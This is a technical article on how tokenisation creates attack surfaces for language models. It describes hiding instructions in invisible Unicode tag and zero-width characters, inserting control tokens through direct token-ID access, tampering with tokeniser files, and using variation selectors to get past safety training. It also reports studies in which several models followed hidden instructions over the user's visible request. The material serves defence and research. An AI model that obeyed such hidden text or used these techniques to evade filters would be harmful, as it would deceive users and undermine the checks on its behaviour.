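# Tokenisation as an attack surface for language models: glitch tokens and token-level inspection of inputs

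## How text becomes token IDs, and who can interfere

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, using a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with an integer called its token ID. The network receives only these IDs and uses each one to select a vector for its calculations. Turning text into IDs is called encoding. The model also outputs IDs, and the tokeniser turns them back into text, which is called decoding.

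The conversion from text to token IDs matters for security because a person checking a suspicious message looks at text, while the model receives IDs. Strings that look the same on a screen can produce different IDs. Some IDs stand for tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A few IDs mark who is speaking, which affects how much authority the model gives a message. Each of these problems arises at a particular step of the conversion.

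### From characters to vectors

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), a guide to the company's open-source tokeniser library, uses the Japanese phrase お誕生日おめでとう ("happy birthday") as an example. A reader sees nine characters. Software identifies each one by its code point, the number the Unicode standard assigns to it; the first, お, is U+304A. To store or send the text, software encodes the code points as bytes in UTF-8, which uses one byte for a plain English letter and up to four for other characters. お becomes the three bytes E3 81 8A (in hexadecimal), and the whole phrase takes 27 bytes.

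The tokeniser groups those bytes into tokens, and different tokenisers group them differently. The phrase is 14 tokens in r50k_base, the vocabulary of GPT-3, and 8 in o200k_base, which GPT-4o uses. The older vocabulary splits お into two tokens, E3 81 and 8A, neither of which is a character by itself. The newer one gives お its own ID, 8930, but still splits 誕 across two tokens and puts と and う together in one. A token is a string of bytes listed in the vocabulary, and it need not match a word or a character.

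The model then uses each ID as a row number in a table of embeddings, which are vectors of numbers learned during training. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines the vocabulary as a mapping from strings to the integers 0 to |V| − 1, where |V| is the number of tokens, and the table has one row for each integer. The *Prompt Embedding Inputs* documentation page for vLLM, a popular engine that runs open-weight models, describes the same process of converting text to token IDs and then looking up their vectors in a learned matrix. The size of the integer means nothing, so tokens 8930 and 8931 are not related just because their IDs are adjacent.

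These tables are large. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two open-weight gpt-oss models use a vocabulary called o200k_harmony, with 201,088 tokens and a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token. The input table therefore holds about 579 million numbers. A second table of the same shape, at the model's output, turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. Together, the two tables make up the 1.16 billion embedding parameters that OpenAI lists.

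The look-up gives the model row 8930 instead of the bytes E3 81 8A, so any information the model has about the characters inside a token must come from training. How the tokeniser cuts a word therefore affects what the model can reuse. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that if "dogs" is split into "dog" and "s", the model can use what it learned about "dog" and must combine that with a plural ending. If "dogs" is one token, a single vector represents both the animal and the plural.

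Decoding is simpler than encoding. The tokeniser looks up the bytes for each ID, joins them, and reads the result as UTF-8. In its description of *tiktoken*, OpenAI calls byte-pair encoding, the method the library uses, reversible and lossless. Encoding a text and then decoding the IDs does return the original text, but someone can also write a list of IDs that decodes to ordinary text and differs from the list the tokeniser produces for that text. Someone can also write IDs whose bytes aren't valid UTF-8, such as the token for the single byte 8A, which the library prints as the replacement character �. This is why OpenAI warns that decoding tokens one at a time can lose information, and offers a separate function that returns the raw bytes.

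### A tokeniser small enough to work by hand

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as Philip Gage's 1994 compression method, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes with a single unused byte. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems then had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and struggled with any others, a particular problem in German, where writers often build new compounds. The adapted method starts from single characters and merges frequent neighbours into longer units, which keeps common words whole and splits rare words into familiar pieces. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) critically describe BPE as still the de facto standard.

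Suppose the only letters are l, o, w, e and r, with IDs 0 to 4, and the training text consists of "low" five times, "lower" three times, "were" twice and "lore" once. Training counts every adjacent pair of tokens, turns the most frequent pair into a new token with the next free ID, rewrites the text with that token, and counts again.

| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | New ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
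| 1 | l + o | 9 | lo | 5 |
| 2 | lo + w | 8 | low | 6 |
| 3 | e + r | 5 | er | 7 |
| 4 | low + er | 3 | lower | 8 |

The designer picks the vocabulary size in advance, here nine, and training stops when the vocabulary reaches that size. The intermediate tokens "lo", "low" and "er" stay in the vocabulary even where a longer token has largely replaced them.

Encoding involves no counting. OpenAI ships tiktoken with a short teaching version of the algorithm, of which the genetics project GeneNetwork hosts a copy, and the loop in it is easy to follow. Split the word into its smallest units. Look at all adjacent pairs and find the one whose merge came earliest in training. Merge it, look again, and stop when no remaining pair has a merge. The library doesn't even keep a separate list of merges, because a token's ID doubles as its priority. For "lower" the loop runs like this:

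| Merge applied | Pieces | IDs |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | l, o, w, e, r | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| l + o | lo, w, e, r | 5, 2, 3, 4 |
| lo + w | low, e, r | 6, 3, 4 |
| e + r | low, er | 6, 7 |
| low + er | lower | 8 |

The word "rower" did not appear in the training text. Of its four pairs (r+o, o+w, w+e, e+r), only the last has a merge, so the word ends as r, o, w, er, with IDs 4, 1, 2, 7. "Owl" has no applicable merge and stays as three letters, with IDs 1, 2, 0. Neither word causes an error, but they take more tokens, and the model has to assemble their meaning from smaller parts. Sennrich and colleagues made this point with nearly the same toy example, in which the training words were "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and the unseen word "lower" was split into "low" and "er".

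The toy vocabulary can't fully encode "slower" because it has no s. Some tokenisers replace a missing character with an "unknown" token, so the character is lost. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokeniser of Google's T5 model can't represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

For a given text and tokeniser, the loop always produces the same ID sequence, called the canonical tokenisation. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing faulty tokens, distinguishes it from all the other ID sequences that decode to the same bytes. In the toy vocabulary, the canonical tokenisation of "lower" is the single ID 8. The sequences [6, 7] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] also decode to "lower", but this tokeniser will never produce them from that word. They are non-canonical tokenisations, and longer strings have a great many of them.

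### Bytes, chunks and leading spaces

Production tokenisers avoid the missing-letter problem by starting from bytes. The teaching code in GeneNetwork's copy begins with one token for each of the 256 possible byte values and does not allow a smaller vocabulary. Since any text is a string of bytes, the tokeniser can encode any text, including scripts and symbols absent from its training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) points out that valid UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 values; F5 to FF, for instance, never occur. A vocabulary with all 256 therefore has entries that no valid text can produce.

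Of the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested, those from the Llama, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek families use byte-level BPE in the style of tiktoken. The Gemma and Mistral models use BPE as implemented in SentencePiece, another tokeniser library, which handles leading spaces differently and falls back to single bytes for characters missing from the vocabulary. A finding about one type of tokeniser may therefore not apply to the other.

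Before the merges, a fixed pattern (a regular expression) splits the text into chunks, roughly words. Merges never cross between chunks, so "New York", though common, can't be a single token in most tokenisers. GPT-2's pattern lets a chunk of letters, digits or punctuation start with a single space, so "hello world" becomes "hello" and " world", with the space in the second token.

A word at the start of a text and the same word after a space are usually different tokens, with different IDs and embeddings. OpenAI's guide gives the example of the string "2 + 2 = 4". Under r50k_base, the first 2 is ID 17 and the second, which has a space in front of it, is ID 362. Under cl100k_base, the vocabulary of GPT-4, both are ID 17 and the space before a digit is a separate token, so the string takes seven tokens instead of five. The difference comes from the splitting pattern. The cl100k_base pattern,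 which appears in a copy of tiktoken's source code on the website Glama, no longer lets a space join a run of digits. It also limits each run to three digits, so 1337 splits into 133 and 7.

An analyst who wants to know which tokens a model received therefore needs that model's exact tokeniser, including the pattern it uses to split text. A closely related tokeniser will often produce token IDs that look plausible but are wrong.

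### Built first, then frozen

Developers build the tokeniser before they train the model. They usually train it on a separate, smaller dataset, which, according to Land and Bartolo, ideally resembles the model's training data. They then have little choice but to freeze it, because the model learns an embedding row for each token ID, and renumbering the vocabulary afterwards would give every moved token the wrong row.

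Many developers skip the first step and take a tokeniser from another model. Meta reused GPT-2's for its OPT models, and both the Pythia models and MPT-7B-8k use the tokeniser that the research group EleutherAI made for GPT-NeoX-20B. Alqahtani and colleagues want developers to design the tokeniser and the model together instead, though they accept that many groups can't retrain a large model from scratch and that well-judged reuse can be the better choice. Their objections to reuse are mostly about languages and efficiency. Reuse also matters for security, because a string that was frequent in the tokeniser's dataset gets an ID even if the model's own data hardly contains it, which leaves that string's row in the model's table barely trained.

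It is hard to tell from released models how much the choice of tokeniser affects behaviour, because they also differ in data and architecture. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, with the same architecture, initialisation and data sources, and changed only the tokeniser. The models differed notably on standard benchmarks and in how well they handled typos and odd Unicode characters. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, but tokenisers pack different amounts of text into a token, so the model that used raw bytes was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser on 471. The researchers checked this choice by retraining four of the models on equal amounts of text, and they count compression as part of what a tokeniser contributes. Counting it seems fair, but it means that the tokeniser effect in their results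 includes the effect of training on more text.

Vocabularies have grown a good deal since the translation systems of 2015. Among the models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2026, vocabulary sizes range from 32,000 entries in Mistral-7B to 262,144 in the two Gemma 4 models, with 128,256 in Llama 3.1 and 248,320 in Qwen3.8. The o200k_harmony tokeniser, with 201,088 entries, falls within the same range. A larger vocabulary shortens the sequences that the model has to process, but it also has room for more rare strings.

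### Control tokens

A chatbot conversation can include the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and perhaps a web page returned by a search tool. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of IDs. To mark where one message stops and the next begins, developers reserve a few vocabulary entries, called control tokens, that don't stand for any text. A fixed pattern called the chat template wraps each message in these tokens before it goes to the model.

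OpenAI (2025) documents one such format, harmony, for the gpt-oss models. ID 200006 opens a message and is followed by a short header giving the speaker's role. ID 200008 then marks the start of the content, and 200007 closes the message. ID 200005 introduces a "channel", which separates the model's private reasoning from the answer meant for the user. The model uses 200012 to call a tool and 200002 to signal that its answer is finished.

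The guide prints a real sequence, and that key is enough to read the last part: 200006, 173781, 200005, 17196, 200008, 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13, 200002. These tokens open a message, give its role as "assistant" and its channel as "final", start the content, and signal a stop after it. The content is "2 + 2 = 4." Its first seven IDs, which cover everything except the full stop, match the ones OpenAI's tokeniser guide gives for the same sum under o200k_base. This is expected, because harmony's vocabulary is o200k_base with extra control tokens.

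No merge produces these entries. tiktoken keeps them in a separate table that pairs each readable name with a reserved number, and OpenAI's instructions for extending the library show a developer adding two of them in two lines of code. Land and Bartolo describe them as manually defined tokens that typically bypass the normal splitting step. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicting instructions by role, giving priority to system messages, then developer messages, then user messages, and finally tool output. Control tokens mark each message's role for the model. If a user types the readable name of a control token into a chat box, the software should encode it as ordinary characters, but whether it does depends on its configuration.

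### Three levels of access

The harm an attacker can do at any of these steps depends on what they can access. Three levels of access cover most cases.

An attacker with text access can supply only characters. Anyone who types into a hosted chatbot or sends messages to a commercial text API has this access, and so does someone who never contacts the model but writes a web page or e-mail that an AI agent later reads. The provider's software applies the chat template and runs the tokeniser; OpenAI tells developers who reach gpt-oss through an API that they needn't worry about the format. The attacker can use strange characters and rare strings but can't choose the token IDs. If the software works correctly, it produces the canonical tokenisation of the attacker's text, and the attacker can't insert control tokens.

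Token-ID access lets an attacker bypass the tokeniser and send a list of integers, which can include non-canonical sequences, reserved control IDs, or tokens that no text would produce. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has this access. vLLM accepts a prompt as a string or a list of token IDs. If the operator enables this, it also accepts embedding vectors, which need not correspond to any token in the vocabulary. Hosted services offer token-ID access less often. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for an older endpoint, allows arrays of tokens as a prompt but names only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002 as models. The practical risk is that a company puts an open-weight model behind its own web service and passes requests to the engine without checking which kind of prompt they contain.

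An attacker with file access can change the tokeniser's files or the model's weights. On a hosted service, only the provider and its staff should have this access, though an intruder on its servers could gain it. With open-weight models, everybody has it for their own copy. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could retrain a released model to get around its refusals, and that the company couldn't revoke access afterwards. A copy that somebody has altered and republished is more worrying for an ordinary user. Tokeniser files are small and easy to edit, and an altered one can give the wrong IDs to a sound model. One defence is to include the file's expected hash, a checksum that changes if the contents change, in the code that loads it. In the source code that Glama reproduces, tiktoken's loader for cl100k_base includes such a hash for the vocabulary file.

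An attacker at one level does not always have the access of the levels below it. For example, someone who plants an altered tokeniser file on a download site changes how the victim's model receives everyone else's text, but may never send the model any text themselves.

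## Strings that look the same but encode differently

Unicode can often encode text that looks the same in more than one way, and a byte-level tokeniser treats each encoding as a different input. An attacker can send such text with no access beyond the text input. Most cases are innocent, such as text typed on a foreign keyboard or pasted from a PDF, so a service can't simply reject them all.

### Accents, borrowed letters and odd spaces

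Unicode can represent é in two ways. The composed form is the single code point U+00E9, which UTF-8 stores as the bytes C3 A9. The decomposed form is a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which prints above the preceding letter. UTF-8 stores this two-character sequence as 65 CC 81. The two forms share no bytes, so the merges that build one can't build the other.

The splitting pattern can make the encodings of the two forms differ more. GPT-2's pattern counts a composed é as a letter and keeps "café" in one chunk, but it doesn't count a combining accent as a letter, so it splits the decomposed word into "cafe" and a lone accent. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a vocabulary can contain two tokens that both print as é, one for each form, and that the model then has to learn that they mean the same thing.

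Letters from another script cause a similar problem. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, the blogger paultendo gives the examples of Cyrillic а (U+0430), Greek ο (U+03BF) and Cherokee Ꭺ (U+13AA), which look like Latin a, o and A. Replacing the a in "bank" with the Cyrillic letter changes the bytes from 62 61 6E 6B to 62 D0 B0 6E 6B. The token "bank" contains the byte 61, so it no longer matches, and the tokeniser has to represent the word with smaller tokens.

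Differences between spaces are even harder to notice, though a space before a word usually changes the word's ID. The non-breaking space (U+00A0), which word processors insert to keep two words on one line, looks like an ordinary space but has the bytes C2 A0 instead of 20. GPT-2's pattern groups a space with the following word only if it is an ordinary space. If the space in "hello world" is non-breaking, it becomes a separate chunk, and "world" gets the ID it would have at the start of a text.

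Altıntaş and colleagues replaced some Latin letters in easy multiple-choice questions with lookalikes from other scripts, then tested their 14 models, which differ only in their tokenisers. On average the models lost 11% of their original accuracy. Losses ranged from 3%, for the models with the XGLM and Phi-3 tokenisers, to 28%, for the one with Aya's. The benchmark has only 40 base questions per language, so a gap of a few points may reflect just one or two answers. The models still got most of the altered questions right, so a lookalike letter usually makes a word harder to read but not unreadable.

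### Characters that leave no mark on the screen

Many Unicode characters have no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of all 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories. The researchers displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and 130 left no visible trace in any of them. They warn that some of the 130 may still show up in certain browsers or editors.

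The most familiar examples are zero-width characters. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting, and the zero-width joiner (U+200D) signals that they should connect. Each takes three bytes in UTF-8, and placing one inside a word changes the tokens around it.

When Altıntaş and colleagues inserted zero-width characters into questions, the models' accuracy barely changed in Chinese but fell by 24% on average in Persian. The researchers think this is because Persian separates words with spaces and uses zero-width characters in ordinary spelling, so a misplaced one can disrupt both. Of the 14 tokenisers, only mBERT's and XGLM's remove zero-width characters or replace them with something standard. The model using mBERT's tokeniser lost the least accuracy in Persian, at 9%, but the one using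 XGLM's lost 19%, slightly more than the one using BLOOM's, which keeps the characters.

Tag characters occupy Unicode's Tags block, U+E0000 to U+E007F. The block contains an invisible counterpart for every printable character in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, each at a fixed distance from the original. Unicode created the block for labelling the language of a text and later abandoned that use. It then brought most of the block back for emoji flags, though papers on the subject often call the whole block deprecated. The flag of Scotland, for example, is encoded as a black flag followed by a short run of tag characters.

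Yeung (2026), in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, a post for the security company HiddenLayer, mistakenly places tag characters in Unicode's private use area. Private use code points have no standard meaning, while Unicode has assigned a name and a purpose to each tag character. The mistake may have arisen because the main private use area begins at U+E000, which has one zero fewer than U+E0000, where the tag block begins.

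The 256 variation selectors occupy two ranges, U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF. A selector follows a visible character and indicates which form of it to display, such as a coloured heart instead of a black one. Ordinary text needs only one selector at a time, but the encoding allows long runs of them. Yeung reports that writers can hide text in variation selectors as well as in tag characters.

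Hidden characters also often survive copying. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) passed a document containing 256 bytes of hidden text through common software. Word, Google Docs, Gmail, Outlook, Slack and the teaching platforms Canvas and Moodle all preserved the hidden text, as did PDFs exported as text. Posts on X and some versions of Apple Notes lost it.

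### How a rare code point becomes several tokens

No vocabulary has a token for every Unicode character. When a character has no token of its own, most tokenisers represent it with tokens for its individual bytes, a method called byte fallback. A tokeniser without byte fallback can lose the whole word that contains the character. Altıntaş and colleagues found that mBERT's tokeniser turns the Turkish word "ineğin" ("of the cow") into a single "unknown" token.

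Yeung prints the IDs that DeepSeek's tokeniser produces for a string of tag characters. Four of the groups are enough to show the pattern, once the UTF-8 bytes stand next to them:

| Code point | Counterpart of | UTF-8 bytes | DeepSeek IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+E0001 | none (old language-tag marker) | F3 A0 80 81 | 178, 257, 225, 226 |
| U+E0070 | p | F3 A0 81 B0 | 178, 257, 226, 111 |
| U+E006C | l | F3 A0 81 AC | 178, 257, 26665 |
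| U+E0020 | space | F3 A0 80 A0 | 178, 257, 225, 257 |

ID 178 stands for the byte F3, 257 for A0, 225 for 80 and 226 for 81. In the last row, 257 appears twice because the byte A0 does. The third row has only three IDs because DeepSeek's vocabulary contains a token, 26665, for the byte pair 81 AC. Yeung explains that a tag character takes three or four tokens, depending on how common its last bytes are. An invisible letter therefore takes several times as many tokens as a visible one, and a long run in which the pair 178, 257 keeps recurring is easy to recognise.

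The table also helps explain how a model can read text that people cannot see. The first two bytes are the same for every tag character, and the last two identify the letter. Each hidden letter therefore always becomes the same group of tokens, as in a simple substitution cipher. Models are trained on many other characters split into byte tokens, since rare Chinese characters and emoji are often encoded this way. Yeung suggests that models trained on enough text learn to rely on the last two bytes of each group. This is plausible, but the post describes no experiment that tests it.

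The DeepSeek token IDs show that the tokeniser passes on the bytes of the tag character itself, so the model has to connect those bytes to the visible letter. This contradicts the simpler account from Aiersilan and colleagues, in which chatbots tokenise each tag character as the matching ASCII byte.

### How often models act on hidden text

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, ran the larger of two recent measurements. He took 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to reply with a specific wrong answer. Half of the altered questions used tag characters, and the other half used a binary code in which eight zero-width characters spell one letter, so a 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters. Some prompts gave no hint that anything was hidden, others named the code points involved, and others explained the full decoding rule. Graves tested five models, with and without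 a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers, including some to unaltered questions. An answer counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and left out the correct one.

| Model | Complied, no tool | Complied, Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
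| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These rates average over all levels of help, so they overstate the risk for most users. When Graves gave no hint and no tool, compliance was at most 1.1% for every model. With the tool but no hint, it was between 0 and 11%. The hints were in the system prompt, which outsiders don't normally control, so the no-hint rates apply to someone who can only plant text in a web page. The high rates mostly measure whether a model can decode the text once told how, which a model that can run code can do easily.

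The two codes worked on different models. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of them but about 70% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects the cause is a difference between the companies' tokenisers or training data, but he did not inspect the tokenisers.

Aiersilan and colleagues report much higher compliance without any hints. They built a tool for teachers that hides an instruction in a homework assignment to reveal chatbot use. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the hidden text asks the model to open its reply with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a fixed code word. They ran 12 trials on each of 13 model configurations, up to July 31, 2026. Claude 3 to 4, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast, the GPT-4 family and the largest Qwen3 model included the code word every time. Six configurations,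 among them the GPT-5 series and three Llama models, never included it.

The Claude results are hard to reconcile with Graves's, who found almost no unprompted compliance in Claude 4 models without tools. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A model can add a reminder and a code word and still do the homework, whereas Graves's hidden instruction conflicted with the visible question, and he did not count replies that gave both answers. Aiersilan and colleagues also tested closed models through consumer chat products, where Graves used APIs, and they based their ratings on other people's reports as well as their own trials. Graves's numbers are the better guide to how often hidden text overrides what the user asked for. The homework study suggests that hidden instructions succeed far more often when they are compatible with the visible task.

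Their explanation for the Llama failures looks wrong. They say Llama's tokeniser loses tag characters, but Altıntaş and colleagues list the Llama 3.2 tokeniser as using byte fallback with no normalisation, so it should encode them much as DeepSeek's does. A hosting service may have removed the characters first, or the models may have received them and done nothing. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI strips tag characters before GPT-5 receives the text. Google has said it doesn't regard the channel as a security problem in Gemini and has no plans to remove it.

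Behaviour changes quickly between versions. In further tests in August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden instructions in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing unusual, and Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them and did not act on them. The researchers also tried adding a visible sentence that told the model to ignore instructions in the pasted text, or to treat that text as data. Either sentence cut compliance to at most one trial per model, but a user has to suspect something before adding one.

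Graves also cites earlier work in which researchers used variation selectors to get past models' safety training.

### What normalisation repairs

The obvious defence is to convert text to a standard form before encoding it. The Unicode Consortium defines four such forms. NFD splits composed characters into their parts and puts the marks in a fixed order. NFC does the same, then rejoins the parts wherever a composed character exists. Under either form, both spellings of é produce the same bytes, 65 CC 81 for NFD and C3 A9 for NFC. The Consortium tells programmers to treat strings that differ only in such spellings as equal.

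NFKD and NFKC also replace characters that Unicode classifies as stylistic variants with their simpler equivalents. *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on a tool for evaluating automatic transcription, gives the example of 𝔗 (U+1D517), a capital T in old German lettering. NFKD and NFKC turn it into an ordinary T, while NFC and NFD leave it unchanged.

| Pair of strings | NFC or NFD merges them? | NFKC or NFKD merges them? |
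|---|---|---|
| Composed and decomposed é | yes | yes |
| Styled 𝔗 and plain T | no | yes |
| Non-breaking and ordinary space | no | yes |
| Cyrillic а and Latin a | no | no |
| A word with and without a zero-width space | no | no |
| A sentence with and without tag characters | no | no |

Unicode normalisation keeps lookalike Cyrillic and Latin letters distinct because they belong to different alphabets, and it doesn't merge letters based on appearance. Cyrillic р, for example, looks like Latin p but stands for an r sound, so merging the two would corrupt ordinary Russian text.

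Few tokenisers apply Unicode normalisation themselves. Of the 14 that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, Qwen-3's and Aya's apply NFC, TokenMonster's applies NFD and XGLM's applies NFKC. The other ten, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, apply none. The two spellings of é therefore get the same token IDs in Qwen-3 but different ones in Llama 3.2.

NFKC helps a lot with styled letters. Altıntaş and colleagues rewrote questions in full-width, script, double-struck, circled and similar characters. The model with XGLM's tokeniser, which applies NFKC, lost 9% of its accuracy, while each of the other 13 lost at least 58%. But NFKC can't undo every style, and on upside-down text the XGLM model lost 87%, against an average of 60%. Normalisation also can't explain why the XGLM model did so well on lookalike letters, since NFKC doesn't change them. The model with Phi-3's tokeniser, which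 normalises nothing, did equally well on those letters, and the model with Aya's, which applies NFC, did worst.

More training reduces the damage from unusual characters only a little. The average loss on all kinds of Unicode styling was 46% for 20 released models, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and 53% for the 14 experimental models.

NFKC can also change the meaning of a text. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102. A model whose tokeniser applies NFKC cannot distinguish the two in its input or produce the superscript in its output. For this reason, the Consortium recommends the K forms mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers, which include usernames and variable names. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on preparing text collections for linguistic research, notes that critics call these forms "destructive" but adopts NFKC anyway, and suggests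 recording the original characters as metadata. A service that screens prompts could likewise keep the original message alongside the normalised copy.

### Lookalike lists and the cost of stripping

Unicode publishes a separate file, confusables.txt, for lookalike letters from different scripts. According to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, it maps about 6,565 characters to others that look like them. A program can use the file to convert each of two strings to a "skeleton" and then compare the skeletons. If a new user tries to register as "admin" with a Cyrillic а, the skeleton matches that of the real "admin", and the site can refuse the name.

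The Unicode Consortium distinguishes lookalikes within one script, lookalikes across scripts, and "whole-script" cases, in which each string uses a single script but the two scripts differ. A common shortcut is to flag any word that mixes alphabets, which catches "bank" with one Cyrillic letter but misses whole-script cases such as "scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters.

The file is meant for detecting lookalikes, and using it to rewrite text causes errors. The file and NFKC map 31 characters differently. One is the old long s (ſ), which the file maps to f because of its shape and NFKC maps to s because of its meaning. Rewriting every confusable character would also turn much ordinary Russian and Greek into a mixture of alphabets. The comparison works well for usernames, where the program has a list of names to protect. A free-form prompt has no such list, so someone has to choose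 in advance which words to check for.

No form of normalisation removes invisible characters, so some developers delete them. Graves recommends deleting every character in the Tags block, as do Aiersilan and colleagues. This does little harm, mainly turning the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags.

Zero-width characters have more legitimate uses. Many emoji, such as families and some professions, consist of several emoji joined by zero-width joiners, and split into separate pictures without them. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep a prefix such as *mi-* from connecting to the following verb. Without variation selectors, some emoji appear as plain black symbols, and some Japanese names no longer show the form of a character that their owners use.

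Even neighbouring languages need different normalisation rules. *grapheme-kit* (2026) describes text-processing software for Tamil and Sinhala. The software applies NFC to both languages, then makes corrections specific to each, because NFC leaves some equivalent spellings encoded differently. It deletes the zero-width joiner and non-joiner from Tamil text, but Sinhala needs the joiner to spell common words, including the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka". For Sinhala, the software instead corrects the order and composition of certain signs.

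Graves therefore recommends that filters look for the patterns that hidden messages produce. A single joiner between two Persian letters is normal, but 96 zero-width characters in a row between two English words have no ordinary use.

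## One string, many token sequences

A non-canonical tokenisation represents the same bytes as the canonical one but with different token IDs, whereas lookalike characters change the bytes that reach the tokeniser. Most strings have many non-canonical tokenisations, but almost none of these sequences appear in training.

### Counting the ways to cut a word

A short rule counts the possible sequences, or segmentations. Let N(j) be the number of ways to cut the first j characters of a string into tokens. The last token must start at some earlier position i, and there are N(i) ways to cut everything before it. So N(0) = 1, and after that:

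N(j) = the sum of N(i) over all i where the piece from i to j is in the vocabulary.

The toy vocabulary has nine entries: l, o, w, e, r, lo, low, er and lower. For "lower", the rule gives the following counts, with N(i) in brackets after each possible last token.

| j | Text so far | Possible last tokens | N(j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l | l (1) | 1 |
| 2 | lo | o (1), lo (1) | 2 |
| 3 | low | w (2), low (1) | 3 |
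| 4 | lowe | e (3) | 3 |
| 5 | lower | r (3), er (3), lower (1) | 7 |

The seven sequences are [8], [6, 7], [6, 3, 4], [5, 2, 7], [5, 2, 3, 4], [0, 1, 2, 7] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. Only [8] is canonical.

The number of segmentations grows exponentially with length. No token spans the join in "lowerlower", so that string has 7 × 7 = 49 segmentations, and ten copies of "lower" in a row have about 282 million. A string of n characters has at most 2 to the power n − 1 segmentations, since each gap between characters can be cut or left uncut. How close a real string comes to this limit depends on the vocabulary. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, counted the segmentations of sentences from a translation benchmark. An average Bengali sentence had roughly 10 to the power 64 under Gemma 3's tokeniser but only about 3,400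 under Qwen3's, which already splits Bengali almost into single characters and so leaves little to split further.

The same counts can be used to pick a segmentation uniformly at random. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, run the rule from the end of the string to count the segmentations that start with each token. For "lower", two start with "l", two with "lo", two with "low" and one with "lower". Choosing the first token in proportion to these counts, then doing the same for the rest of the word, makes all seven segmentations equally likely.

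### How well models read unusual segmentations

Zheng and colleagues used this method to test three models on 20 benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. They changed only the segmentation of each question. One version split the canonical tokens at random, and the other split the whole text into single characters. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on average.

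| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The top row is surprisingly good, given that none of the models had trained on such input. It is also the best of the three, and the averages hide large losses. OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% on an easy science test when the text arrived as single characters. The percentages also slightly overstate how well the models coped, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. On COPA, which has two options per question, OLMo-2 dropped from 93.8% to 60.2%. It kept 64% of its original score but did only ten points better than random guessing.

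Splitting the text into smaller pieces generally hurt performance more. The models also handled fragmented questions better when they wrote out an answer than when they had to pick a letter immediately. The researchers suggest that this is because models write their output in normal tokens even after a fragmented question, so a longer answer gives them some familiar context to work from.

For some tasks an unusual segmentation helped. The researchers built four tasks in which the spelling of the input matters and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

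| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a string | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing a description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The alternative tokenisation was single characters for the first three tasks and a different grouping of digits for arithmetic. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right nearly doubled accuracy. It gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, the same groups a person would mark with commas.

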